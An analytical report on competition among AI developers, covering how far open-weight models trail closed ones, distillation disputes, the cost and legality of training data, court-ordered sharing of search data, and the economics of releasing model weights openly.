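Moonshot has come close to the frontier with a much smaller business than the leaders. Fortune reported that its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much people use a company's models, because Moonshot charges less and other companies can run its models themselves. Even so, Moonshot probably learns from far fewer users than Anthropic does.

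How far open-weight developers trail closed ones depends on the test. On its capability index, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates for cybersecurity and following furniture-assembly instructions. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another cybersecurity estimate from the British government's AI safety institute.

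| What the estimate covers | Date in 2026 | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, allowing for measurement error | January to May | 4 months |
| General capability, requiring a higher score | January to May | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, British institute | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months |
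| General capability, Raschka | December | 93 days |

The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. The average gap was 8 points on the index. Open-weight models would need about seven months to gain that much at the rate Ivanov measured for them, 13.3 points a year.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* estimates their lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Leading developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparisons of public models can understate the gap.

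A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows that on one index in June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long ago a closed model reached 51, and GLM-5.2's developer might need much longer to reach 60.

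Axios cites Kimi K3's release in July as a sign of how quickly a lead can disappear. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. But those benchmarks were not specifically about cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the cybersecurity gap is still within Amodei's range.

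The lag also varies over time. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance, such as reasoning models, and pulls ahead until others work out how to reproduce it. An estimate made just after an advance will therefore overstate the leader's lasting advantage, and an estimate made just before the next advance will understate it.

If user data were making the leaders improve much faster than everyone else, the lag should have widened considerably as ChatGPT and Claude gained users. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. This is evidence against a powerful feedback loop from user data, but the loop could be stronger than it looks if copying has cancelled out part of its effect.

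### Cheaper versions of the same capability

Followers can take customers without reaching the frontier, because older capabilities quickly become cheap. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost in January 2025, a few months after o1's introduction. These drops are faster than the halving every eight months that Goldstein and Salib cite for training costs, partly because they include unusually large jumps.

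By July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 from Claude Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune. The cheaper models are less capable, so they may need more tokens for the same job or fail at it. If K3 can do a job, it costs less than Fable unless it needs more than 3.3 times as many tokens.

Goldstein and Salib's point that high prices don't last therefore applies even to skills that a leader developed with its users' help, unless followers find those skills hard to reproduce.

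### What distillation can transfer

Distillation helps a follower learn from a leader without having the leader's users. A developer gives a strong model many problems, collects its written answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning may give a model only one score for a long attempt, but distillation gives it a target for every token of a good answer. If user data has improved the strong model's answers, the model trained on them gains some of that improvement.

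Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the results of DeepSeek training smaller Qwen models on answers from R1. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, MATH is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the source | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
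| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on the two harder tests. Distillation therefore transfers narrow, well-defined skills cheaply, but much of the ability to solve the hardest problems doesn't carry over to a small model. Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and their benchmark scores can exaggerate how well they do on other work.

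Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill. The leading American developers have about ten times as much computing power as many of their Chinese and open-weight rivals. A threefold saving would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to just over threefold, so those rivals would be much closer but still behind.

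Distillation is also a poor substitute for practice on long tasks, because an agent has to recover from its own mistakes, and another model's successful answers may never include those mistakes. Followers therefore still need their own environments and large-scale reinforcement learning, which are expensive.

Followers can copy research ideas as well as model outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But a follower has to find out which details matter and then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving during that time. Leaders can also copy ideas from open developers' papers.

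### The dispute over copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but objects to rivals training on a company's models without permission. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Earlier that month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' capabilities, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

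Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, about 25 times what is needed to distil R1. A transfer that large could make a real difference, but its size doesn't show how much it improved any particular model.

The dispute grew in July, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models, including Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, whose point was that Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Other critics said the US officials had offered no evidence. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers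 Reporter’s Question*, and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation.

Xian's reply is strong evidence that Fable's answers did not play a large part in K3's pretraining, but it doesn't rule out distillation. A developer can add distilled answers late in training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models. The index that yaroslavvb copied on 17 June already had a score for Fable 5, so some outsiders had probably tested it before July, though this doesn't show that Moonshot had access to it.

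Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude when Moonshot released it in January. Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, but the model could also have picked up the name from Claude conversations that people had posted online.

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges that distillation from closed American models contributed relatively little, at most, to Moonshot's K3. He attributes the model's strength to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, model design and training environments. If he is right, leaders could slow followers by keeping their best models private, but couldn't rely on this to stop them. A leader that withheld a model would also lose paying customers and the data from their use.

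## Who owns scarce data and who may use it

A follower can learn from a leader's answers, but the owners of newspaper archives, patient records and search logs can refuse to share them. A learning curve that flattens early therefore protects competition only if rivals can get the first batch of data, which improves quality the most. In the earlier example of such a curve, one period of data cut the quality advantage an entrant needed from 1.2 to 0.2. An entrant that can't lawfully get that data still needs the 1.2 advantage, even though later batches are worth little.

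### What licensed data costs

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 78 deals for AI training data from announcements, company filings and press reports. Most data deals are private, so the record is incomplete. These are some of the larger or more informative ones:

| Data | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp's newspaper content, to OpenAI | over $250 million across five years |
| Tempus's anonymised patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years |
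| Reddit's user posts, to Google | about $60 million a year |
| *The New York Times*'s articles, to Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith's magazines, to OpenAI | at least $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins's non-fiction, to Microsoft | $5,000 a book |

Most licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can license the same data to several developers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the News Corp deal as an exception and say that exclusivity raises the price. An exclusive deal does little harm to competition if rivals can license similar newspapers, but it could do a lot of harm if the data has no close substitute.

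News Corp also receives part of its payment as credits for using OpenAI's models. A publisher that builds those models into its own systems will find it harder to switch to another developer, so OpenAI may gain a long-term customer as well as access to an archive.

Only 7 of the 24 major deals pay the people who created the data. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors, and *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its revenue from AI licensing, but Reddit's users and News Corp's journalists get nothing. Whether creators are paid makes no difference to what an entrant pays today, but leaving them unpaid could reduce the supply of good new writing later.

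The first five licences in the table would cost a single buyer about $215 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August, but roughly all of Moonshot's. A start-up with $20 million could afford little beyond the magazines.

These fees put small developers at a disadvantage partly because they are mostly fixed. Reddit's $60 million fee comes to $6 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers and $600 for one with 100,000. Data owners could remove most of this disadvantage by charging a share of revenue instead, though they would then earn very little from an entrant that failed.

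Licensed text also can't replace free text. If a book contains 100,000 tokens, HarperCollins's price works out at five cents a token, so a trillion tokens would cost $50 billion. Even the richest developer couldn't build a pretraining collection at that price. The cost of entry therefore depends much more on whether developers can keep using web pages and books without a licence.

### Copyright

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training on books without permission was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the writers suing it had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. Neither ruling binds other courts. In August 2026, Oderinwale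 and Kazlauskas still described the legal status of training data as uncertain, even for a buyer who investigates it.

Anthropic settled the rest of its case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and agreed to delete the pirated files. Microsoft paid HarperCollins more per book, but that payment bought permission to use the books, while Anthropic's settlement was for past copying.

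Suppose a newcomer wants to train on half a million books. If it can legally use copies that it buys for $20 each and scans, it needs $10 million plus the cost of scanning. If it has to license each book at $5,000, it needs $2.5 billion. Alsup's approach would therefore keep entry fairly cheap, while a general duty to license would leave book-based training to a handful of companies.

Legal uncertainty probably favours large developers too. Anthropic survived a $1.5 billion settlement, but a similar claim would bankrupt most start-ups, and investors may avoid start-ups that could face one.

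### Blocked and paid access to websites

Website owners can ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, block the crawlers or charge for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges AI companies for each page they crawl. At a tenth of a cent a page, a billion pages would cost $1 million and 100 billion would cost $100 million, so a newcomer could afford a careful selection of pages but not the whole web.

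*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes how big platforms bar outsiders from scraping data that the platforms themselves use or sell. X limited access to its posts, which its sister company xAI uses for training. Google trains models on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so would break YouTube's terms.

Radsch argues that such companies gain more from combining user data, licensed data and synthetic data than from any one of them. This may be true of Google, but it can't fully explain who leads, since Meta still trails OpenAI and Anthropic, which own no social network.

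Developers that collected their data before these restrictions probably keep some advantage. Deleting a dataset doesn't undo the training, and a model trained on it can generate synthetic text for training later models. But many ordinary web pages from those years are also in Common Crawl, which newcomers can download. The advantage is more likely to come from material that was never in a public archive, such as scanned books and video transcripts. It also fades for material that goes out of date. Every developer needs text about new events, so owning a source that keeps producing it matters more in the long run than having copied that source early.

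In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. One concern is that publishers can't refuse without risking their traffic from Google Search. Another is that YouTube's creators have to let Google use their videos, while YouTube's rules bar rival AI developers from using them.

Possible remedies would affect entry differently. Letting publishers withhold their content from Google would reduce Google's data without giving its rivals any, whereas opening YouTube to other developers would give them a source they can't reproduce.

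### The American search case

Courts and regulators have done more to widen access to search data than to any other kind of data. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) describes the American case. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Google must share parts of its web index and its data on users' searches and clicks with "qualified competitors", though it can keep its advertising data. Its contracts to be the default search engine can last no more than one year.

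Many details remain open, including how often Google must hand over user data and which competitors qualify. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) explains that an independent technical committee advises on both questions. Both sides have appealed.

Google particularly objects to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). It argues that if it revealed trade secrets and then won its appeal, it could never recover them. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google also says the data-sharing order would endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans.

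In May, Mehta refused to suspend the order because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it would do. MLex (2026) reports that the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. Google is still contesting the duty to share more than two years after the monopoly ruling. The company and the department have jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

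### The European order

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer rivals anonymised search data since March 2024. Google offered the data, but almost nobody wanted it. On 16 July 2026, the Commission told Google in detail what it must provide. The table draws on Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

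| | Google's approach | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries rivals get | Those that at least 30 signed-in users typed in 13 months | Most, except unusually long ones and those with rare terms such as full names |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots with search | Excluded | Included |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing it |

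Google's 30-user threshold removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries from the data it offered rivals. The removed queries were the rare ones, which rivals needed most. In the Cliqz experiment, extra data kept helping with rare queries long after it had stopped helping with popular ones.

The new rules are meant to protect privacy without removing every rare query. Google must first strip out names, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can link one person's searches. It then removes queries containing rare terms, which might be passwords or street addresses. Finally, it makes location and device details vague enough that each user shares them with at least 1,000 others. A question such as "why does my dishwasher smell of fish" could stay in the data even if only one person asked it, because every word in it is common.

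A chatbot that searches the web can therefore qualify, but its developer may use the data only to improve search, not to train a general-purpose model or systematically copy Google's results. The order might help a chatbot find better web pages to base its answers on, but it does very little to help a newcomer build a frontier model.

The entry conditions also exclude some newcomers. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also either have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. A four-year-old AI company that added search last year would not qualify, however much money it had. Companies that qualify must pass an independent audit before they receive any data, and again every year.

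Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google challenged the order in court in late September and asked the judges to suspend it while the case is pending, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

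The Bing study suggests that the order, even if it survives, will barely change Google's share of ordinary search. The order could affect AI search more, since AI search products are newer and their users may have weaker habits.

### China's shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers face a shortage of Chinese-language text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If that share applied to the estimated 200 to 500 trillion tokens of public text, there would be 2.6 to 6.5 trillion tokens of Chinese. Much of the best material is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share it with outside developers. Chinese publishers have also begun to ban AI training on their work.

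In June, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked datasets for AI training by 2028. They will cover manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, farming, self-driving cars and robots.

The shortage of Chinese text hasn't kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, as Moonshot's 93-day lag shows. They can train on English text, and much of what a model learns about mathematics or programming carries over between languages. The shortage probably matters more for Chinese law, literature and everyday speech.

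The subjects the plan covers suggest that it mainly addresses a different shortage, that of private records held by factories, hospitals and banks. If the government opens these datasets to every Chinese developer, competition within China could increase. If it also keeps foreign companies out, Chinese developers could gain an advantage in industrial AI that foreign rivals couldn't buy. These effects depend largely on whether the owners contribute their useful records or only the ones they don't mind sharing.

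### Whether governments should make firms share

Compulsory sharing is easiest to defend for search logs. Google records them anyway, no rival can collect as many, and Google still has its own copy after sharing. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing also removes the cost advantage that makes a market tip towards one firm.

Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, are more sceptical. They think regulators should worry less about data than about ordinary network effects. A company with few users can buy data or write a better algorithm, but a new social network still needs its users' friends to join. In their model, the firm that can create the most value for customers wins even if it starts with less data, unless customers face switching costs. Customers can still end up paying too much, because a leader with a long head start has little need to offer them a good deal. But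 forcing firms to share data might not lower prices, because it also weakens an entrant's incentive to discount.

Giving rivals more data also does nothing about the inattention and unfamiliarity that kept many people from using Bing. The American limit on default contracts addresses both problems more directly and may do more for competition than the data-sharing order.

A larger objection is that companies will collect less data if they have to share it. This objection seems strong for data that somebody has to pay to create, and weaker for search logs, which Google needs for its own product anyway. Suppose a set of legal training tasks costs $10 million to write, and any rival can demand a copy for $100,000, the cost of sharing it. Each developer would do better to wait for another to pay for the tasks, so perhaps nobody would write them. If five developers had to split the full cost,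 each would pay $2 million and the project might go ahead. A price based only on the cost of sharing therefore suits data that a company collects as a by-product, but not expert-made tasks.

The European order also limits the risk that rivals will rely on Google forever. Rivals can't see the latest week of searches, and their access ends after five years, so they have some reason to develop their own technology.

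The order's effect on privacy is harder to judge. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that the order would expose private searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The Commission says its technical and contractual rules make the risk of identifying anyone insignificant. Google has an obvious interest in opposing the order, but its objection has some merit, because a leaked search log can't be recalled and an audit may discover a breach only after it has happened. The order partly addresses this by letting the Commission revise the rules if new tests reveal weaknesses.

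Stricter privacy rules can also weaken competition. Hagiu and Wright point out that a rule that makes it harder to learn from new customers slows an entrant but hardly affects an incumbent that has already learned what it needs. Applying the same rule to both firms can therefore protect the leader.

Search remedies apply only to a dominant company, so they don't cover most scarce data, such as hospital records. Hospitals may be reluctant to sell patient records for fear of being blamed if a buyer misuses them. Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Neither Consent nor Property*, simulated a Chinese market in which hospitals sell data to AI firms. Trade and the overall benefit to society were both higher when the buyer was liable for harm, since the buyer controls what happens to the data after the sale. The simulation relied partly on language models to stand in for human decision-makers, so its results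 are only suggestive. Buyer liability could also favour the largest developers, because a small one may be unable to insure itself against a leak of millions of patient records.

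## When firms with scarce data release their models openly

Even without a court order, a company can share some of what it learned from scarce data by publishing a model trained on that data. It usually keeps the data private, so followers get a finished model but can't use the data to train the next one.

### What a developer can publish

A developer can publish a model's weights, its code and its training data separately.

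- **Weights** let anyone who downloads them run the model, adapt it to a new job and train other models on its answers.
- **Code** may cover only how to run the model, which gives little away, or also how the developer trained it.
- **Data** is what the model learned from. With the data, a rival could train a new model from the beginning, filter the material better or combine it with its own.

Developers have reasons to publish the weights but keep the data private. Weights become outdated within months, while ten years of hospital records can help train every later model. The developer may also have no right to share the data. A newspaper that sells licences to its archive, for example, won't want a buyer to give the archive away. And a published list of copied books would give their authors evidence for a lawsuit. These reasons probably explain why the open releases that Mozilla examined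 left out their full data recipes.

### When release pays

A simple rule describes the commercial side of the decision. Release pays if

C > F + L

C is the added revenue from complementary products, which people buy to use with the model, such as cloud hosting or chips. F is the model fees the developer loses because people can run the model without paying. L is the value to rivals of what they learn from the weights. If C is 30 and F is 20, release is profitable only if L is less than 10.

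The rule counts a rival's gain as the developer's loss. This is about right if the two compete for the same customers, but it overstates the loss if the rival works in a different market.

The learning curve affects L. Suppose the model was trained on patient records, and a rival with n thousand records of its own could earn 50 × n/(n + 10) from a similar model. Suppose also that the released weights help the rival as much as another 20,000 records would.

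| Records the rival already has | Value of the leak to the rival | Developer's gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 19.0 | −9.0 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 90,000 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

A developer with a million records may learn almost nothing from the next thousand, but its weights are still valuable to a rival with very few. Diminishing returns therefore encourage openness only when rivals also have plenty of data, as they do with public text. Where data is scarce, releasing a model helps rivals more, so companies have more reason to stay closed, and followers can expect less generous releases in the fields where they need them most.

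Release also can't be undone, which makes waiting valuable. Suppose the leak will cost either 4 or 14, with equal probability. The average is 9, so the rule favours release, with an expected gain of 1. But if waiting six months would reveal the true cost, the developer could release only if it were 4, and gain 6. Its expected gain would then be 3, minus any loss from the delay. The same reasoning applies to safety, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't recall weights that turn out to be dangerous.

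### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The rule takes fees and revenue as given, but a developer can change its prices when it changes how open it is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies both choices together. The November 2026 version has three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its model. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, adapts the model for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee.

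Openness, η, covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including its weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. In the first period, the incumbent chooses its openness, η₁, and either a high or a low fee. The deployer then chooses Q₁, how much work to put into adapting the model, and people use the application in proportion. The deployer's costs are

- first period: cQ₁²/(1 + η₁)
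- second period with the incumbent's model: cQ₂²/((1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂))
- second period with the entrant's model: cQ₂²/((1 + η₁)(1 + η₂))

Here c sets the general cost of adaptation, and k measures how much the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model makes that model cheaper to adapt later. The incumbent's first-period openness, η₁, also lowers the cost of adapting the entrant's model, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations when it switches. In the second period both developers open fully and charge the low fee, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

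kQ₁ ≥ η₁

In other words, the deployer's experience has to be worth at least as much as the help that the incumbent's openness gives the entrant. This leaves the incumbent with three strategies:

- **Harvest.** The incumbent opens fully, charges the high fee while it has no rival, and lets the deployer leave.
- **Defend.** It keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to make the deployer stay.
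- **Dominate.** It charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model much more and gains more experience. The incumbent can then be more open without losing the deployer.

The table shows one case of each, using values from some of the paper's charts. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the two possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can't exceed 1.5. Total benefit is the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

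| | k = 0.15 | k = 0.20 | k = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's best strategy | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Use in the first period | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Use in the second period | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Total benefit | 154 | 56 | 159 |

Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. At k = 0.15, the incumbent would have to cut openness to 0.23 to keep the deployer, which would lose it too much business in the first period. At 0.20, keeping the deployer is worth that loss. At 0.26, experience ties the deployer to the incumbent so firmly that the incumbent earns more by charging little and raising openness again.

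### How compulsory openness can backfire

If the law requires full openness, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer at k = 0.26, because even at the low fee kQ₁ would reach only 1.46, just short of 1.5. It then has no reason to charge a low fee and switches to Harvest. The higher fee cuts first-period use from 5.4 to 3.1, which lowers total benefit by 13.0. In the second period, the deployer moves to the entrant's model, which is now cheaper to adapt, and total benefit rises by 8.4. Society ends up slightly worse off, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

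With these numbers the trap is small. It appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the model covers, and at k = 0.26 it reduces the total benefit by about 3%. At k = 0.20 the same law would raise the total benefit from 56 to 154. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can reuse its experience with the entrant's model. The paper therefore gives good reason to watch how developers change their prices after an openness law, but it does little to justify opposing every such law.

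In this model, only the deployer learns from use. Its staff learn how to write instructions for the incumbent's AI model and where it tends to fail. The base model does not improve, whereas in a data feedback loop it would. If the incumbent also learned from use, it would have another reason to keep the deployer.

Xu and colleagues use a single measure of openness, which can't show what happens when a developer publishes weights but withholds data. They leave that case for future work. Nobody has measured k, but they suggest doing so by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing how much work each team needs to adapt that model and a rival's to new tasks.

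### Meta closes its models and reopens some

Meta published the weights of its Llama models until 2025. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing them didn't undercut Meta's revenue. By July 2025 he was more cautious about releasing models openly because of the safety risks from superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The company used the model in its own assistant and offered selected partners a private preview. Fortune (2026) noted that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it hoped to open-source later versions.

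Meta has since done so in part. In August, it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reports that Muse Glimmer came out on the same day as a long essay in which Zuckerberg argued for American open-source AI. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of the model's weights, but not of its training data.

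Zuckerberg's 2024 argument concerns only lost fees. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Meta (2026) told investors in July that AI was improving its apps and its advertisers' results. But a better model helps Meta sell advertising whether or not outsiders can download it, so most of this revenue isn't a gain from release. The actual gain is harder to see, but outside programmers may make the model cheaper to run, and some researchers may prefer to work for a company that publishes.

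Lost fees matter more to Meta now that it sells access to its models through its own developer service. The licence for Muse Spark Open protects some of that income. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that developers can build the model into their own software without paying, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its annual gross revenue passes $20 million.

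The timing suggests that Meta also wanted to limit what rivals could learn, since a model's weights reveal less of value once its owner has a better model. Meta released Muse Spark Open six months after the first Muse Spark and three days after Muse Wonder. According to the news site AiSeek (2026), Meta considers Muse Spark Open less capable than Muse Wonder.

How much rivals could learn also depends on the skill. In Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85, so Moonshot probably had little to learn from it about coding. On a test of choosing the right software tools, Muse Spark Open's 89.2 was the highest score of any model Meta listed, so its weights could be more useful to rivals there.

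Meta kept data that would be hard for others to collect. Riley cites Hugging Face's account that training relied on "real developer workflows", including long debugging sessions. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta can also train on nearly every conversation people have with its assistant, although it has added an incognito mode. Future conversations can give Meta new training data that rivals can't get by copying the published model.

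Xu and colleagues' analysis fits Meta less well. It predicts that a developer will open its model fully if it also owns the application that uses it, because the application can't switch to a rival. Meta runs its own assistant but closed Muse Spark anyway. The prediction probably fails because the paper holds the quality of the base model fixed, so it leaves out the risk that a competing developer will use the release to build a better model. The Next Web (2026) gave a similar explanation in April, arguing that publishing a model gives up the advantage of a private design while rivals are trying to catch up.

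Safety is another possible explanation. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people who download a model can run it without the protections in Meta's own services. Meta says the model met its safety thresholds for release. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will approve the criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them.

Both competition and safety would lead Meta to close its best model first and open an older one later, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. If Meta kept a model closed even though it had passed every safety check for open release, competition would be the more likely reason.

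Zuckerberg gives other reasons for reopening. He told Axios that he worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk, and he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) notes that Meta has had trouble keeping up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it may also be reopening to regain momentum. A company that isn't leading loses less in fees when it gives a model away, and it may need the attention more.

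### OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone sell services based on them without paying OpenAI. It kept its flagship models closed. OpenAI said the release would help smaller organisations that couldn't afford proprietary models or needed more control.

OpenAI probably gave up little in fees by releasing gpt-oss. Customers who wanted a free model could already download one from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so OpenAI mostly gave up business it had already lost or would soon lose. Each open release therefore reduces the revenue other developers would lose by releasing their own models. Some programmers who start with gpt-oss may later pay for OpenAI's stronger models, though this would be hard to measure from outside the company.

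OpenAI also treated the release as irreversible. Before publishing the weights, it trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The test is some evidence that OpenAI cared about safety as well as fees and leaks. But safety can't fully explain why OpenAI keeps its best models closed, since those models also bring in most of its revenue from developers.

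Alibaba has a more obvious complementary product. It publishes Qwen models and charges companies for running them on Alibaba Cloud. By August 2026, according to a Hugging Face count that Xu and colleagues cite, people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen. Programmers therefore use Qwen widely, but the count doesn't measure how many of them pay Alibaba, because other cloud companies can host the same weights. Suppose release creates 100 of extra spending on hosting and Alibaba wins 30% of it, for a gain of 30. If Alibaba loses 20 in fees by releasing the model, release is profitable as long as the leak costs less than 10. If Alibaba won only 15% of the hosting, release would lose money even without a leak.

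Qwen also fits the paper's account of learning. A company that has spent a year writing tests and instructions for Qwen will find the next Qwen easier to adopt than an unfamiliar model. Alibaba can benefit from that experience without seeing any of the company's data. Alibaba, which runs some of China's largest shopping sites, can also publish Qwen without giving competing shops its customers' records.

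Unlike most developers, Nvidia also publishes many of the datasets behind its Nemotron models. Its main business is selling chips, so it has little to fear from a rival model. The State of AI points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than a handful of large providers. If another developer uses Nvidia's data to train a better model, it will probably do so on Nvidia's chips. The leak would then benefit Nvidia, so the rule favours publishing the data as well as the weights.

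Nvidia's models are also behind the best open ones, so it gives up few fees by releasing them openly. In Meta's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on a test of AI agents, less than half of Muse Spark Open's 61.8. Nvidia keeps private the chip designs that protect its main business. The data it publishes doesn't protect that business, so it isn't scarce in that sense.

### Patient records and protein structures

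Biology offers a sharper contrast, because some of its data is public and some is very hard to obtain. Tempus, which runs genetic tests for cancer patients, has hard-to-obtain data and licenses it in a deal that brings in about $67 million a year. If Tempus published a model trained on that data, and its customers then needed only half as much data, it would lose about $33 million a year unless the free model brought in more from other products, such as its genetic tests.

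Privacy adds to the case against release. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, and a patient whose genetic data leaks can't change her genes. Tempus can control who sees its records, and on what terms, by licensing the data, but anyone can copy published weights. The rule and the privacy risk both favour selling access, so we can't tell from Tempus's choice which matters more.

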